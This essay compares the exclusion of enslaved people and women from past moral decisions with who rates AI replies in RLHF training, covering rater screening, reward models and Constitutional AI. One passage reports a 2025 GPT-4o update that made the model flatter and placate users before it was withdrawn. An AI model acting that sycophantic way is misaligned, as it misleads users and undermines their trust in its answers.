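# Exclusion of affected groups from historical moral consensus and from AI rater pools

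## Affected groups, moral consensus and how AI learns from raters

A moral consensus is broad agreement about right and wrong among the people whose views are counted. How strong it looks depends partly on who is counted. If forty people in a hundred would object to a practice and nobody asks them, the other sixty can all agree, and the result will later look like the agreement of the whole community. Something close to this happened in South Carolina in December 1860, when a state convention voted 169 to 0 to leave the United States, largely in defense of slavery. About 57 percent of the state's people were enslaved, and they had no vote for the delegates and no seat at the convention.

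Abolitionists, who campaigned to end slavery, and suffragists, who campaigned for women's right to vote, each argued against a moral consensus that the people with the most at stake had almost no part in forming. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar worry. Companies train conversational systems such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human judgments. People compare or react to replies, and training makes the system more likely to write what those people preferred. A fairly small group therefore helps determine what the system treats as kind, offensive or fair. Does this group leave out the people a moral question affects most, somewhat as nineteenth-century electorates did? The answer depends partly on who does the rating and partly on what happens between a rating and a finished model.

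### Who counts as affected, and how a group goes missing

An affected group consists of the people, or other beings, who bear the main consequences of the answer to a moral question. Membership depends on the question, so wheelchair users are the affected group for a joke about wheelchairs but not for an argument about inheritance tax. An affected group can be large (women were about half of the population that suffrage laws governed), and its members need not use the AI system. When a manager asks a chatbot how to word a dismissal, the employee is an absent third party, someone who is affected by the reply but neither requested it nor rates it.

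Deciding which group bears the "main" consequences requires a moral judgment. Abolition also had consequences for slaveholders, who lost money and could easily make their views heard. Identifying the enslaved as the main affected group means judging that a person's liberty outweighs another person's claim to own them. Few people now dispute that judgment, but the parties to debates over policing or abortion do dispute who bears the heavier consequences. On those issues, it is safer to refer to several affected groups and ask about each.

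The simplest way for a group to be left out is that nobody recruits it. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 were all free men, and they decided how enslaved people would count toward a state's seats in Congress. A modern case is InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that became a template for training chatbots on ratings. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, it had about 40 raters, and the researchers acknowledged that this group did not represent the full range of people who would use the models or be affected by them.

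Other people could not take part even if invited. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read or write, which kept most of them from using newspapers or written petitions. Rating today is online work, usually for adults, so a fourteen-year-old or a prisoner without internet access is excluded however widely a company advertises. Raters must also know the task's language. InstructGPT's raters were mostly English speakers, and its training data was almost entirely in English.

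Animals and future people cannot speak for themselves on any question, so somebody has to represent them. When the British Parliament passed an act against the cruel treatment of cattle in 1822, people argued on the cattle's behalf. If a farmer now asks an AI system how many hens will fit in a shed, the raters who judge the reply may care a great deal about hens, but they are all human. Animals and future people cannot object if their representatives get their interests wrong.

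Finally, a group can take part in a decision and still be outvoted. Just before the Civil War, Black men could vote on equal terms with white men in five New England states, where fewer than 1% of residents were Black. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for cases where AI training fails to take a minority's preferences into account when ethics requires it. Coyne traces it to two ordinary procedures, dropping raters whose answers stand out and treating their disagreement as noise to average away. Dropping these raters can unintentionally exclude a group that would otherwise only have been outvoted.

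If a sample contains a few members of a group, an analyst can count their answers more heavily, which is known as reweighting. Reweighting cannot fix a coverage gap, where the sample has no members of the group.

### From two replies to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text from a vast body of writing. The model is fluent, but it also reproduces the harmful and biased speech in that writing. Coyne describes how RLHF then shapes the model's behavior. Raters rank possible replies, and the developer combines their rankings where several people judged the same replies. The developer uses the results to build a reward model that can score any reply, then trains the AI system toward replies that score highly. RLHF uses comparisons because, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of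 an online textbook on RLHF, it is far easier to tell which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

In a hypothetical case, someone preparing a party speech asks an AI system for a joke about wheelchair users, and the system drafts two. In reply A, the punchline is that the man in the wheelchair cannot get up. In reply B, a woman in a wheelchair describes the strangers who congratulate her on buying milk. Ten raters compare the two. None of them uses a wheelchair, and seven prefer A.

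The form of the question matters. Lambert describes a common layout as a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle; Anthropic's early work used eight points and allowed no tie. But the developer typically reduces the answer to a winner and a loser before training the reward model. A rater who prefers A because it is slightly funnier then counts as much as a rater who rejects A because it is degrading. Wording also matters. Coyne contrasts asking whether the system should be able to produce a reply with asking whether most people would find it offensive. To answer the second question honestly, a wheelchair user must report what they think most people would find offensive, even if their own view differs.

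Next the developer combines the answers. Seven to three makes A the winner. Suppose three wheelchair users now join the pool and all choose B, so that the count becomes seven to six. Under majority rule nothing has changed, and A still wins. If the developer keeps the share of votes instead, support for A drops from 70 percent to 54 percent and the pair is nearly a toss-up. So the choice between a yes-or-no result and a proportion, which looks like bookkeeping, decides whether the newcomers had any influence on this item. (Where only one person rates each pair, there is nothing to combine yet, and the averaging happens when the developer fits the reward model.)

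The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on many such records until it can score any reply. Under a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model, a wider gap between two replies' scores means that raters are expected to prefer the higher-scoring one more often. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course built on the textbook, Lambert lists some of what this single score combines: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, length, and the rater's psychology and culture. These can't be separated again from the score alone. The reward model's purpose is to score replies that no rater saw, so a preference for reply A may carry over to jokes about deaf people or advice on office banter.

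The next step is training. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the system writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. In the invented case, jokes like A become more common over many rounds.

Wheelchair users could have entered this process as raters, or by helping to write the instructions or choose the prompts. As raters, they would still have had to pass screening. For InstructGPT, Coyne reports, the researchers gave a "soft" rejection to raters who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Someone who differed from the researchers only about disability jokes would pass easily, since one subject is a small part of the test, but someone who differed across many sensitive subjects might not. The filter fit the stated aim, because the researchers wrote that they were aligning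 the model to their own preferences. In its 2022 work, Anthropic did not filter raters on agreement, though it banned a small number for very poor work.

### Paid raters, users and AI feedback

The ten raters in the example were paid workers, and Lambert considers it an open question who does this work. Developers usually buy the work from specialist data companies. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing around $500,000 and running for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions beforehand and refine them as they go, and much of the earliest data is discarded. This gives the buyer close control over what raters judge, but the buyer's choice of raters presumably depends on whom the vendor can supply.

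User feedback comes from people using a finished product, who click a thumbs-up or pick one of two replies. They far outnumber contracted raters and surely include wheelchair users. But only the person who made the request rates the reply. If the party speaker laughs at reply A, the speaker approves it, and the guest in the wheelchair never gets to see or rate it. The influence of this feedback also depends on how much weight the developer gives it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it flatter and placate users. The company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and it concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such behavior.

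With AI feedback, a language model compares the replies. In the best-known version, Constitutional AI, it does so using a set of principles written by people. Coyne points out that two kinds of human judgment remain in the process. Designers choose the principles, and the model learns what a word like "harmful" covers from the text it was trained on. A group with no members among the raters might therefore still have some influence through what its members have published, but none over the principles. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that goes further, in which the model being trained identifies the people whom a user's situation could affect and simulates their reactions. A reply that every simulated person accepts ranks above a reply that any of them vetoes. Applied to the joke, this could give a wheelchair user a veto over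 reply A, but the model would be simulating that user.

Two of the leading developers use all of these sources in 2026, as far as their disclosures show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It says the later training aims for behavior in line with Claude's constitution, the company's written principles. The passage on these workers covers pay and workplace standards but gives no figures on who they are. Anthropic's notice on model training adds that human reviewers evaluate several replies to a prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The company also uses feedback from users, conversations that users have opted to share, and Constitutional AI.

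The fullest recent document from OpenAI is its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), issued under European Union rules on September 2. It lists interactions from ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs, along with synthetic data from OpenAI's earlier models and data that OpenAI and its vendors created, some of it with experienced professionals. It does not describe OpenAI's raters or separate ratings from other kinds of interaction. That is less surprising because such summaries are meant to make training data more transparent and to help parties such as copyright holders exercise their rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

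OpenAI has also written principles, in a public document called the Model Spec. In October 2026 it announced, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that it had reorganized them around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. The company has also combined its principles with feedback. In 2025 it explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals to teach its models how to apply the Model Spec. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

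### What the historical comparison has to establish

The claim that AI training repeats the exclusions of the past requires separate evidence that affected people are missing from rater pools, that they judge the question differently from the raters who are present, and that this difference affects the model.

It can be hard to tell whether a group is missing from a dataset, because the dataset may not record who contributed to it. The French government runs a public site where visitors compare AI replies in French. *compar:IA* (2026) explains that the site collects no social or demographic information, in order to protect privacy and keep participation easy. As a result, nobody can describe the users by age, profession or education, or correct for imbalances among them. Wheelchair users might be well represented or wholly absent. The lack of records is a reason to look further, but it does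 not show that anyone is missing.

Even if an audit finds that a rater pool lacks wheelchair users, adding them would not change the scores if they would have split between replies A and B the same way as everyone else. Adding them might still matter for fairness, which is a separate argument. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that a person's social position affects what they are able to know, to argue that often only people in the relevant situation can anticipate how a decision will harm them. This is a plausible reason to expect a difference in general, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is on a given question or whether members of the affected group agree with each other. Some wheelchair users may well think A is the funnier joke. Both questions can be settled only by comparing people's actual judgments.

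The last requirement has no close counterpart in the historical cases, where the path from an electorate to a law was fairly short. A rating passes through screening, combination, a reward model and competing reward signals before it affects the AI system, and a real difference between groups can be lost at any of those stages. A written principle can also introduce a concern that no rater raised. Lambert calls the route from written specification to data to behavior largely unaudited. Because commercial RLHF is closed, outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its raters received, let alone the views of people who never rated anything.

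## Who was counted when slavery and women's suffrage were decided

Historians learn what past populations thought mostly from votes, petitions and printed arguments. People who had no part in a decision are often missing from these records too, so the effect of excluding them is hard to study. An all-male vote against women's suffrage shows only what men thought. Historians can tell whether leaving women out changed the result only if someone asked women the same question at about the same time and recorded the count. Geneva is one of the very few places where this happened.

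### Geneva asks its women, then its men

Swiss women gained the federal vote only in 1971, and for decades before that the Swiss argued about whether most women wanted it. According to the Canton of Geneva's history of the cantonal votes, opponents thought that most did not, and they refused to grant a right they believed only a feminist minority wanted. From 1926, newspapers and feminist groups ran surveys to find out, but few women replied. In October 1951, a polling institute in Lausanne questioned 2,000 women in the French- and German-speaking parts of the country, and most said they would vote against suffrage. In 1951 and 1952 the federal parliament refused several times to hold a national consultation of women.

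Léon Nicole, a member of Geneva's cantonal parliament, proposed that the canton officially ask its women whether they wanted the vote. The suffrage associations hesitated because a "no" or a low turnout would have hurt their cause. Once parliament agreed, they ran an information office for a month and put up posters urging women to vote, and to vote yes out of solidarity. Swiss women over 20 who had lived in Geneva for more than three months were eligible, a total of 72,516. On November 29 and 30, 1952, 58 percent of them voted, with 35,972 in favor and 6,436 against.

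Within a week, four parties had each introduced a motion in the cantonal parliament to amend the constitution. Only men could vote on the amendment. On June 6 and 7, 1953, they rejected it by 17,967 votes to 13,419, according to the Canton of Geneva.

| | Yes | No | Yes share | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, November 1952 | 35,972 | 6,436 | 85% | 58% |
| Men, June 1953 | 13,419 | 17,967 | 43% | 52% |
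| Both tallies added | 49,391 | 24,403 | 67% | |

Adding the women's votes turns a clear defeat into a two-to-one victory, and a reward score fitted to the same tallies would also change sign. Weighting each sex by its number of eligible voters gives about 66 percent in favor, which is nearly the same result because men and women had similar turnout.

Geneva never held this combined vote, and its two halves are not fully comparable. The women's vote was only advisory, while the men were changing the constitution. The men's text also made women who had become Swiss by marriage wait five years for their civil rights, which may have swayed a few voters either way. In each vote, more than four in ten eligible people did not take part.

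With the same number of women voting, the combined majority would hold unless the women's yes share fell from 85 percent to about 55 percent. A less binding question and a six-month gap seem unlikely to account for a thirty-point difference. Abstention is a bigger concern. The 35,972 women who voted yes were 49.6 percent of eligible women, so if every woman who stayed home opposed suffrage, Geneva's women were split almost evenly. That is a worst case, because women who objected could easily have voted no that weekend. Still, the suffrage associations had spent a month bringing out their supporters, and the women who stayed home were probably less keen on suffrage than those who voted.

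The 1951 poll is also evidence against treating the 85 percent as the opinion of Swiss women in general. Part of the difference may be regional. When Swiss men first voted on suffrage nationally, in 1959, they rejected it by 654,939 to 323,727, according to the Swiss Parliament. German-speaking Switzerland rejected it overwhelmingly, while the French-speaking cantons of Geneva, Neuchâtel and Vaud voted in favor. If women's opinions varied by region in the same way, a poll that covered both regions would show much less support than a vote in Geneva. The poll also reached women who might never have gone to a polling station, and it came before the campaign. A 1929 suffrage petition signed by 170,397 women and 78,840 men is evidence of wider support, but a petition doesn't record how many people disagree. The safest conclusion is only that in Geneva, at that moment, the women who voted and the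 men who voted gave opposite answers, and only the men's votes counted.

Geneva's men also had the result of the women's vote six months before their own, so they could not use the usual excuse for ignoring an absent group, that nobody can tell what it wants. But opponents' arguments made the women's answer easy to dismiss. Noël Fontanet, who campaigned against suffrage, described women as easily influenced and in need of protection from the maneuvers of political parties. If that were true, a large yes vote might only show how well the parties had influenced them. Others feared that women would lose their "feminine identity". Publishing an excluded group's views is clearly a weaker remedy than counting those views in the decision.

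The men of Geneva changed their position six years later, when a majority of them supported women's suffrage in the failed federal vote of 1959. By then every party in the canton supported it, according to the Canton of Geneva. That majority opened the way for women to vote in cantonal and communal affairs. It is hard to say whether the 1952 consultation helped persuade the men.

### Massachusetts counts both sexes together

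Massachusetts had tried something similar in 1895, with women and men voting on the same day. Women there had been able to vote for their local school committees since 1879. The Massachusetts General Court's *An Act Authorizing Persons Qualified To Vote For Members Of School Committees* let everyone with that right answer a nonbinding question at the November state election. Acton Historical Society's *Acton Women's 1895 Vote* (2016) gives the wording: "Is it expedient that municipal suffrage be granted to women?"

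Men and women disagreed even more sharply in Massachusetts in 1895 than in Geneva. According to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Campaigning against Suffrage*, 96 percent of the women who voted supported the proposal, compared with 32 percent of the men. It is less clear from published accounts whether the statewide total includes women's votes. The National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts* describes men rejecting the proposal by two to one, while Ballotpedia's *1895 ballot measures* lists 109,174 yes votes (37 percent) and 187,837 no votes without separating the sexes.

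The overall 37 percent in favor must include women's votes, since the act let women vote on the same question and only 32 percent of men voted yes. The percentages imply that about 20,000 to 24,000 women voted, alongside roughly 275,000 men. Counting women's votes raised the share in favor by five points but did not change the outcome. Nearly 110,000 women would have had to vote, with the same 96 percent in favor, to reverse it.

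Few women took part, and both camps had reasons to stay away. Some suffragists wanted a boycott because they thought nothing useful could come of a nonbinding vote. Women who opposed suffrage had to register as voters to vote against it, and a few in Concord did. The organized opponents advised abstention and announced in advance that women's silence at the polls would "not mean consent, but opposition or indifference". In Acton, 21 women registered and 20 voted. The local newspaper called five of them "brave ladies", which suggests that going before the registrars took some courage.

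One side told its followers to stay at home, so a lopsided vote among the women who turned up was almost guaranteed. The 96 percent is therefore weak evidence of what Massachusetts women in general thought, and the low turnout is no better. The women who did not vote included opponents, the indifferent, suffragists who thought the exercise pointless, and presumably some who did not want to face the registrars. Opponents proposed adding all of them to the opposition, but that assumes they were against suffrage, which the vote could have tested.

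Both sides still claimed victory. Within a month, the Man Suffrage Association had analyzed the result in an open letter to the people of the state, *The woman suffrage vote* (Lowell and Saunders). The Women's Anti-suffrage Association in Albany reprinted the letter for use in New York. In its own leaflet, *No woman suffrage vote*, the Albany group argued that women would not get the ballot until a majority of women wanted it. Men did not have to meet this condition, and they kept the vote however few of them used it.

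Twenty years later, Ernest Bernbaum of Harvard was still using the argument. In his introduction to *Anti-Suffrage Essays* (Forum Publications of Boston, 1916), he put opposition among Massachusetts women at 90 percent or more by adding the women who were indifferent to those who were openly opposed. This counted every woman who had not declared her support as an opponent. By that rule, even the women of Geneva would have rejected suffrage, because 49.6 percent of those eligible voted yes.

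Bernbaum's one fair point concerns a 1913 bill that would have let Massachusetts women vote yes or no on suffrage. By his account, suffragists worked against it because they feared the result. Each side seems to have wanted women consulted when it expected them to agree. Only men could vote in the next statewide referendum on suffrage, in 1915, and they rejected it by 133,447 votes.

### Women who campaigned against votes for women

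Thousands of women opposed women's suffrage, and they are the clearest evidence in these cases that members of an affected group can disagree with each other. Thirteen of them formed a committee in Boston in 1882. They came from the city's old families, and their husbands were legislators, professors, doctors, lawyers and businessmen. The committee wrote petitions, and sympathetic men read them to the legislature's committees. One state senator who encouraged this had a wife and daughter among the members. The group became a formal association in 1895, and by 1916 its president, Katharine Balch, counted 36,761 members, including cooks, housemaids, nurses, doctors and lawyers.

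Anti-suffragists had reasons that made sense by the standards of the time. Many believed that men already voted on behalf of their families, and that women did more good through charity, education and private influence than they could with a ballot. They also saw the vote as a duty that suffragists wanted to impose on women who already had enough duties. The National Park Service describes an uglier motive, the fear that suffrage would give immigrant, working-class and non-white women as much access to public affairs as wealthy white women had. Some Black women opposed suffrage because they expected that the vote would in practice exclude them, and a Black anti-suffrage organization appeared in Boston in 1913.

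A legislator who wanted to hear from women in the 1880s would have met the Boston committee early, because its members knew legislators. Suffrage affected them too, but a senator's wife could already get a petition read, while a housemaid had far fewer ways to influence legislators without the vote. Even a well-meaning listener can get a misleading idea of a group by listening to the members who are easiest to reach.

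Some opponents of suffrage later adjusted readily. On election day in 1920, one told a newspaper that she was casting her first vote. "I didn't believe in suffrage, but it's come," she said, and she called voting her political duty, as fighting the ballot had been.

### Enslaved people and the right to petition

Nobody ever formally consulted enslaved Americans about slavery. The 1860 census counted about 3.95 million of them in a population of 31.4 million, or 12.6 percent. In South Carolina, it counted 402,406 enslaved people in a population of 703,708. The state's unanimous secession convention could therefore have represented at most the remaining 43 percent, about half of whom were women and girls, who also had no vote.

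People without a vote had one other formal way to reach Congress, the petition. The American Anti-Slavery Society began a petition drive in 1834, and in 1837–38 abolitionists sent more than 130,000 petitions asking Congress to end slavery in Washington, DC, according to the National Archives' *Struggles over Slavery*. Many of the signers were women. The House of Representatives responded to the drive with what its critics called the gag rule, voting 117 to 68 in May 1836 to set aside every petition on slavery without hearing it, according to the teaching site DocsTeach.

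The House renewed the rule each session and made it stricter. The January 1837 version, reproduced in Readex's *An Engine of the Most Diabolical Oppression*, covered any paper relating "in any way, or to any extent whatever" to slavery. The December 1837 version, transcribed in DocsTeach's *The "Gag Rule" Resolution*, required such papers to lie on the table "without being debated, printed, read or referred". It became a standing rule in 1840, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, and lasted until 1844.

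Northern votes had made the gag rule possible. *John Quincy Adams, Slavery, and the Disappearance of the Right of Petition* (1991) reports that members from free states cast 82 of the 117 votes for the first gag rule, but only 28 of the 114 for the standing rule of 1840, which passed by six votes. The rule thus kept a growing disagreement out of the House's proceedings while Northern support for the rule was falling.

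John Quincy Adams, a former president who now represented Massachusetts, led the opposition. In January 1837 he presented a petition from 150 women of his district, and a member named Glascock objected to receiving it. Wake Forest University's *John Quincy Adams* records that Glascock professed the highest regard for petitions from women but suspected that "mischievous and designing men" had influenced these ones. Fontanet would raise much the same suspicion in Geneva more than a century later, and people who have no standing of their own have trouble disproving it.

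On February 6 Adams went further and told the Speaker that he had a paper from people who said they were slaves (22 of them, according to the clerk's minutes), some of whom had signed with a mark because they could not write. He asked whether the gag rule covered it. Before members knew what the signers wanted, one said he would move to burn the paper, and others shouted for Adams's expulsion. Lewis of Alabama drafted a resolution that described it as a petition for abolition and accused Adams of inciting a slave revolt by "extending to slaves a privilege only belonging to freemen".

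Adams let them go on for a while before correcting them. According to the debate in Wake Forest University's *John Quincy Adams*, he said the paper asked for "the very reverse" of abolition, and Lewis would have to amend his resolution. In a letter to his constituents, Adams explained that the signers begged Northern members to stop presenting petitions for emancipation, because these only made their servitude harder to bear, and wanted the House to expel any member who persisted, which meant Adams himself. He suspected that a master had written the paper and got his slaves to sign it.

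Later accounts sometimes misdescribe the petition. *Gag Rule in Congress* (Gruberg, 2009) calls it a petition for emancipation, which Adams's own statements contradict. Adams's word is the only evidence of its contents, because the Speaker tried to get hold of the paper and failed. But Adams had no obvious reason to invent a petition for his own expulsion, and he had offered to let the House see it.

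The mix-up helps show whether members objected to the petition's opinion or to the people who held it. Southern members had reason to like what the petition asked for, and once they knew, they could have received it and used it against the abolitionists. Instead, five days after Adams's question, the House took up a motion declaring that slaves do not possess the constitutional right of petition. A member named Ingersoll proposed different wording, which said the House could not receive such petitions with due regard for its own dignity, the rights of citizens of the South and West, and the Constitution. A newspaper of the time, preserved in Georgia Historic Newspapers, reported that the House passed the resolutions by large majorities. A Louisiana member had warned that he would consider the Union virtually dissolved if the House voted the other way.

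The code of laws in colonial Massachusetts had allowed every man, "free or not free", to bring a petition to a public court or town meeting. Adams wrote that the question of whether slaves could petition Congress had never occurred to him before. He concluded that they certainly could petition for their own release from bondage, because on that question "their masters could not possibly speak for them".

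His earlier letters show how easily a principle about affected people can be misapplied. In 1835 he told a Quaker correspondent that Congress should not abolish slavery in Washington at the request of people from free states, because it seemed to him "contrary to natural justice" to change one class of people's rights on the petition of another class whom the law would not affect. Another letter from the same day makes plain that he meant the property rights of the District's inhabitants. He used a principle that seems to protect those with the most at stake, but left out the enslaved people themselves.

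### How historians know what enslaved people wanted

Enslaved people could not vote and left few petitions, so historians looking for their views rely on what they did and on what they said when they could speak freely. A few petitions survive from before the gag rule. In 1777 a group of Black men that included Prince Hall, a free man, asked the Massachusetts legislature to end slavery on behalf of the people still enslaved there. Tens of thousands of people ran away, and others revolted. In 1841 captives aboard the *Creole*, which was carrying them from Virginia to be sold in New Orleans, took over the ship and sailed it to the Bahamas, where the British authorities detained those they suspected of murder and freed the rest. Some who had escaped wrote books, including Frederick Douglass in 1845 and Harriet Jacobs in 1861.

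These people were not a random sample of the enslaved. Running away was easier for a young man near a free state than for a mother in Alabama, and those who wrote narratives had already got out of slavery. Many of these writers addressed Northern readers and had abolitionist publishers or editors. Someone determined to believe that most enslaved people were content could correctly point out that most neither fled nor rebelled.

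This is the argument from silence again, as in Massachusetts, and here the penalties for speaking out included whipping, sale and death. One test of it is what people do when the penalties fall. During the Civil War, several hundred thousand enslaved people left their owners for Union lines as the army moved into the South. Leaving had become possible, and it is very unlikely that they had all changed their minds about slavery since 1860.

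South Carolina held what was roughly a second vote in November 1867, when Black men voted for the first time and the state elected delegates to a new constitutional convention. Most of the delegates were Black, and the constitution they wrote opened the vote to men of every race. The comparison is much less tidy than Geneva's, because most white voters stayed away from the polls and a war and a military occupation had come between the two conventions. Still, the contrast between them shows that the unanimous vote of 1860 was not the opinion of the whole state.

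### A convention of reformers

Some campaigners against slavery excluded women from their own meetings. When the World's Anti-Slavery Convention met in London in June 1840, several American societies sent women among their delegates. The convention refused to seat them, and they had to listen from behind a barrier. *History of Women's Suffrage*, by Stanton, Anthony and Gage, devotes a chapter to the meeting and lists the "attempt to silence Woman" among its topics. Elizabeth Cady Stanton had been there, newly married to one of the male delegates.

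The refusal probably made no difference to what the convention concluded about slavery. Everyone in the hall opposed slavery, and the women would have too. They were also not the people slavery affected most. The convention did better than Congress at including those people, since it seated Henry Beckford, who had been enslaved in Jamaica. So excluding a group can be unjust even when it doesn't change an assembly's decision. The women lost their say, and some of them drew conclusions from that about their own position. Eight years later Stanton and Lucretia Mott, one of the delegates the convention had turned away, helped organize the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York.

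### Being counted and being right

Geneva's two votes are good evidence that excluding a group can reverse a measured majority. Swiss supporters of suffrage were wary of arguing that the women's 85 percent proved the men wrong, and the 1951 poll suggests why. If most women really did oppose suffrage that year, a majority test would have made it right to refuse them the vote, at least until the polls improved. The supporters answered that suffrage was a right, which the state owed to women even if only a minority asked for it. On that view, the consultation was useful for winning over men who thought women indifferent, but it could not settle the moral question.

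Bernbaum's side replied that a vote is a burden as well as a right, and that a minority should not impose it on everyone else. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a woman who did not want to vote could stay at home, as more than 30,000 did in Geneva, while a woman denied a vote she wanted had no such remedy. The decision affected the two groups by very different amounts, which a simple head count ignores.

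Slavery is a starker example of the same point. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson sees abolition as a case of moral learning in which the claims of the excluded were essential, and enslaved people surely knew things about slavery that congressmen did not. If Adams's suspicions were mistaken and the 22 signers meant what the petition said, then people with as much at stake as anyone in the country were asking the abolitionists to stop. They may well have had a reason that Northern campaigners needed to hear, if owners were responding to each new petition with harsher treatment. It would not follow that the campaign should end, or that 22 people in Virginia spoke for the millions of others. Adams told the House that he was willing to see their petition received and considered, and that he would agree to "almost anything except to grant the prayer of this petition".

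## Arguments about why the absence of affected people matters

Adams thought that people with so much at stake should get a hearing even if they were mistaken. Philosophers have defended that view in two ways. One is that affected people may know things that others don't, so leaving them out makes a wrong answer more likely. The other is that they may have a right to take part, so leaving them out wrongs them even if the answer stays the same. An AI developer could get missing information from a few well-chosen people, or perhaps from books, but couldn't satisfy a right to take part that way.

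### Power and moral bias

Elizabeth Anderson starts from a broadly contractualist view of morality, on which the right rules for how people treat each other are the ones that everybody could accept together. What people can accept is partly a matter of fact, so nobody can work it out alone. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, a podcast interview, she adds that philosophers are badly placed to try, because they are few and unrepresentative of humanity. Her argument then runs roughly like this:

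1. People who hold power over others, and don't have to answer to them, tend to mistake what they want for what is right.
2. Argument alone rarely corrects the mistake, because the same bias affects how they apply principles and imagine facts.
3. Resistance, protest and testimony by the people under that power can correct it, because these are hard to ignore and bring out facts that the powerful have missed.

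She concludes that moral views deserve more confidence when the less powerful have helped to form them. Their participation doesn't guarantee that the views are correct, but it gives a reason to trust them more, just as blinding the doctors in a drug trial gives a reason to trust its result.

Anderson's example of a well-meaning thinker led astray is Nicolas de Condorcet, the French philosopher, who wrote against slavery in 1781 but wanted emancipation to take decades. As Tam summarizes her reading in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Condorcet imagined that people freed all at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Yet he wanted women to have the vote and equal rights immediately. Anderson takes the contrast as a sign of bias, since he accepted that society was violating the rights of both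 women and enslaved people.

Condorcet was neither a woman nor enslaved, so being an outsider can't by itself explain why he did better by women than by the enslaved. Anderson attributes the difference to his being both more privileged than the people in the colonies and isolated from them. Condorcet was predicting the behavior of people he had little chance to hear from, although a defender could say that emancipation was in fact the riskier reform.

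Slaveholders argued at length that enslaved people were happier than Northern wage workers. Anderson answers that enslaved people kept escaping north, while free workers did not go south in any numbers to be enslaved. This is good evidence, and it came from what enslaved people did, even though they were excluded from the debate.

### Objections to Anderson, and some replies

In the papers that Tam quotes, Anderson concludes that the oppressed "must actively participate" in challenging the rules imposed on them. Those papers rely heavily on the history of slavery in the United States, and one country's history is weak evidence that such participation is necessary.

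In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after emancipation. Freed people who refused to work long hours were growing their own food and spending time with their families, but many white observers took the refusal as proof that they were unfit for freedom. She finds that in all three countries, freed people contested the terms of work and won more freedom than many white abolitionists' principles would have given them. The comparison gives some support to the argument that the absence of affected people matters, but all three cases concern the same institution, and nobody observed what would have happened if the abolitionists had set the terms alone.

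Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, adds the example of the gay rights movement. She thinks coming out worked because people already loved or trusted the relatives and coworkers who turned out to be gay. Cushing recalls a story about Justice Lewis Powell, who voted with the majority when the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's sodomy law 5–4 in 1986. Powell told one of his clerks that he didn't know any gay people. The clerk was gay but had never told him, so working with an affected person did nothing to improve Powell's judgment.

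These cases are a poor test of whether participation leads to the truth, because almost everyone now agrees that the affected group was right in each. To avoid assuming the answer one prefers, Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging a moral change by the process that brought it about. But some processes with wide participation go wrong. Cushing points out that the National Rifle Association also uses the methods of social movements. Anderson agrees that movements are not inherently progressive, and suggests asking whether a movement speaks truth to power. That criterion would disqualify the Boston anti-suffragists, whose husbands included legislators. But applying it requires deciding who is speaking the truth, which the process was supposed to help with.

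Tam argues that one of Anderson's central cases doesn't fit her account. The British campaign against the slave trade began in 1787 and succeeded in 1807. Its founders and most of the people who signed its petitions and boycotted sugar were white Britons. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, who had both been enslaved, campaigned with a group called the Sons of Africa, but Black abolitionists remained a small minority, and people still enslaved in the Caribbean had no direct part. Tam also doubts that biased reasoning was the obstacle. In Tam's view, most Britons already knew that slavery was wrong but went along with the trade because other Britons expected it, and abolitionists moved them by appealing to national honor. If so, more testimony from enslaved people would not have supplied what was missing.

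Anderson could reply that ending the slave trade was the easier half of abolition. When Parliament abolished slavery in 1833, it gave slaveholders £20 million in compensation and the enslaved nothing, and it made most of the freed people keep working for their former owners for years as "apprentices". Sympathetic outsiders got the principle right but settled the terms in the owners' favor. This supports a useful claim, though a weaker one than "must".

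Resistance by affected people was not enough on its own, and it may go on for centuries before the powerful listen. According to 80,000 Hours, whose podcast interviewed the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, enslaved people attacked slavery in many civilizations, but no lasting moral campaign against it appeared before the British one. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the campaign's timing to circumstances around the American Revolution.

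Animals, small children and future people have never campaigned for themselves, yet all have gained some legal protection because other people considered their interests and acted. Anderson could limit her claim to those able to speak for themselves, which is all her cases support. She could add that protection tends to be weak when the protected group has no part in securing it, as with the 1822 cattle act, which punished cruelty and left slaughter legal. But most of the act's supporters presumably thought that animals count for less than people, which would explain the weak protection just as well.

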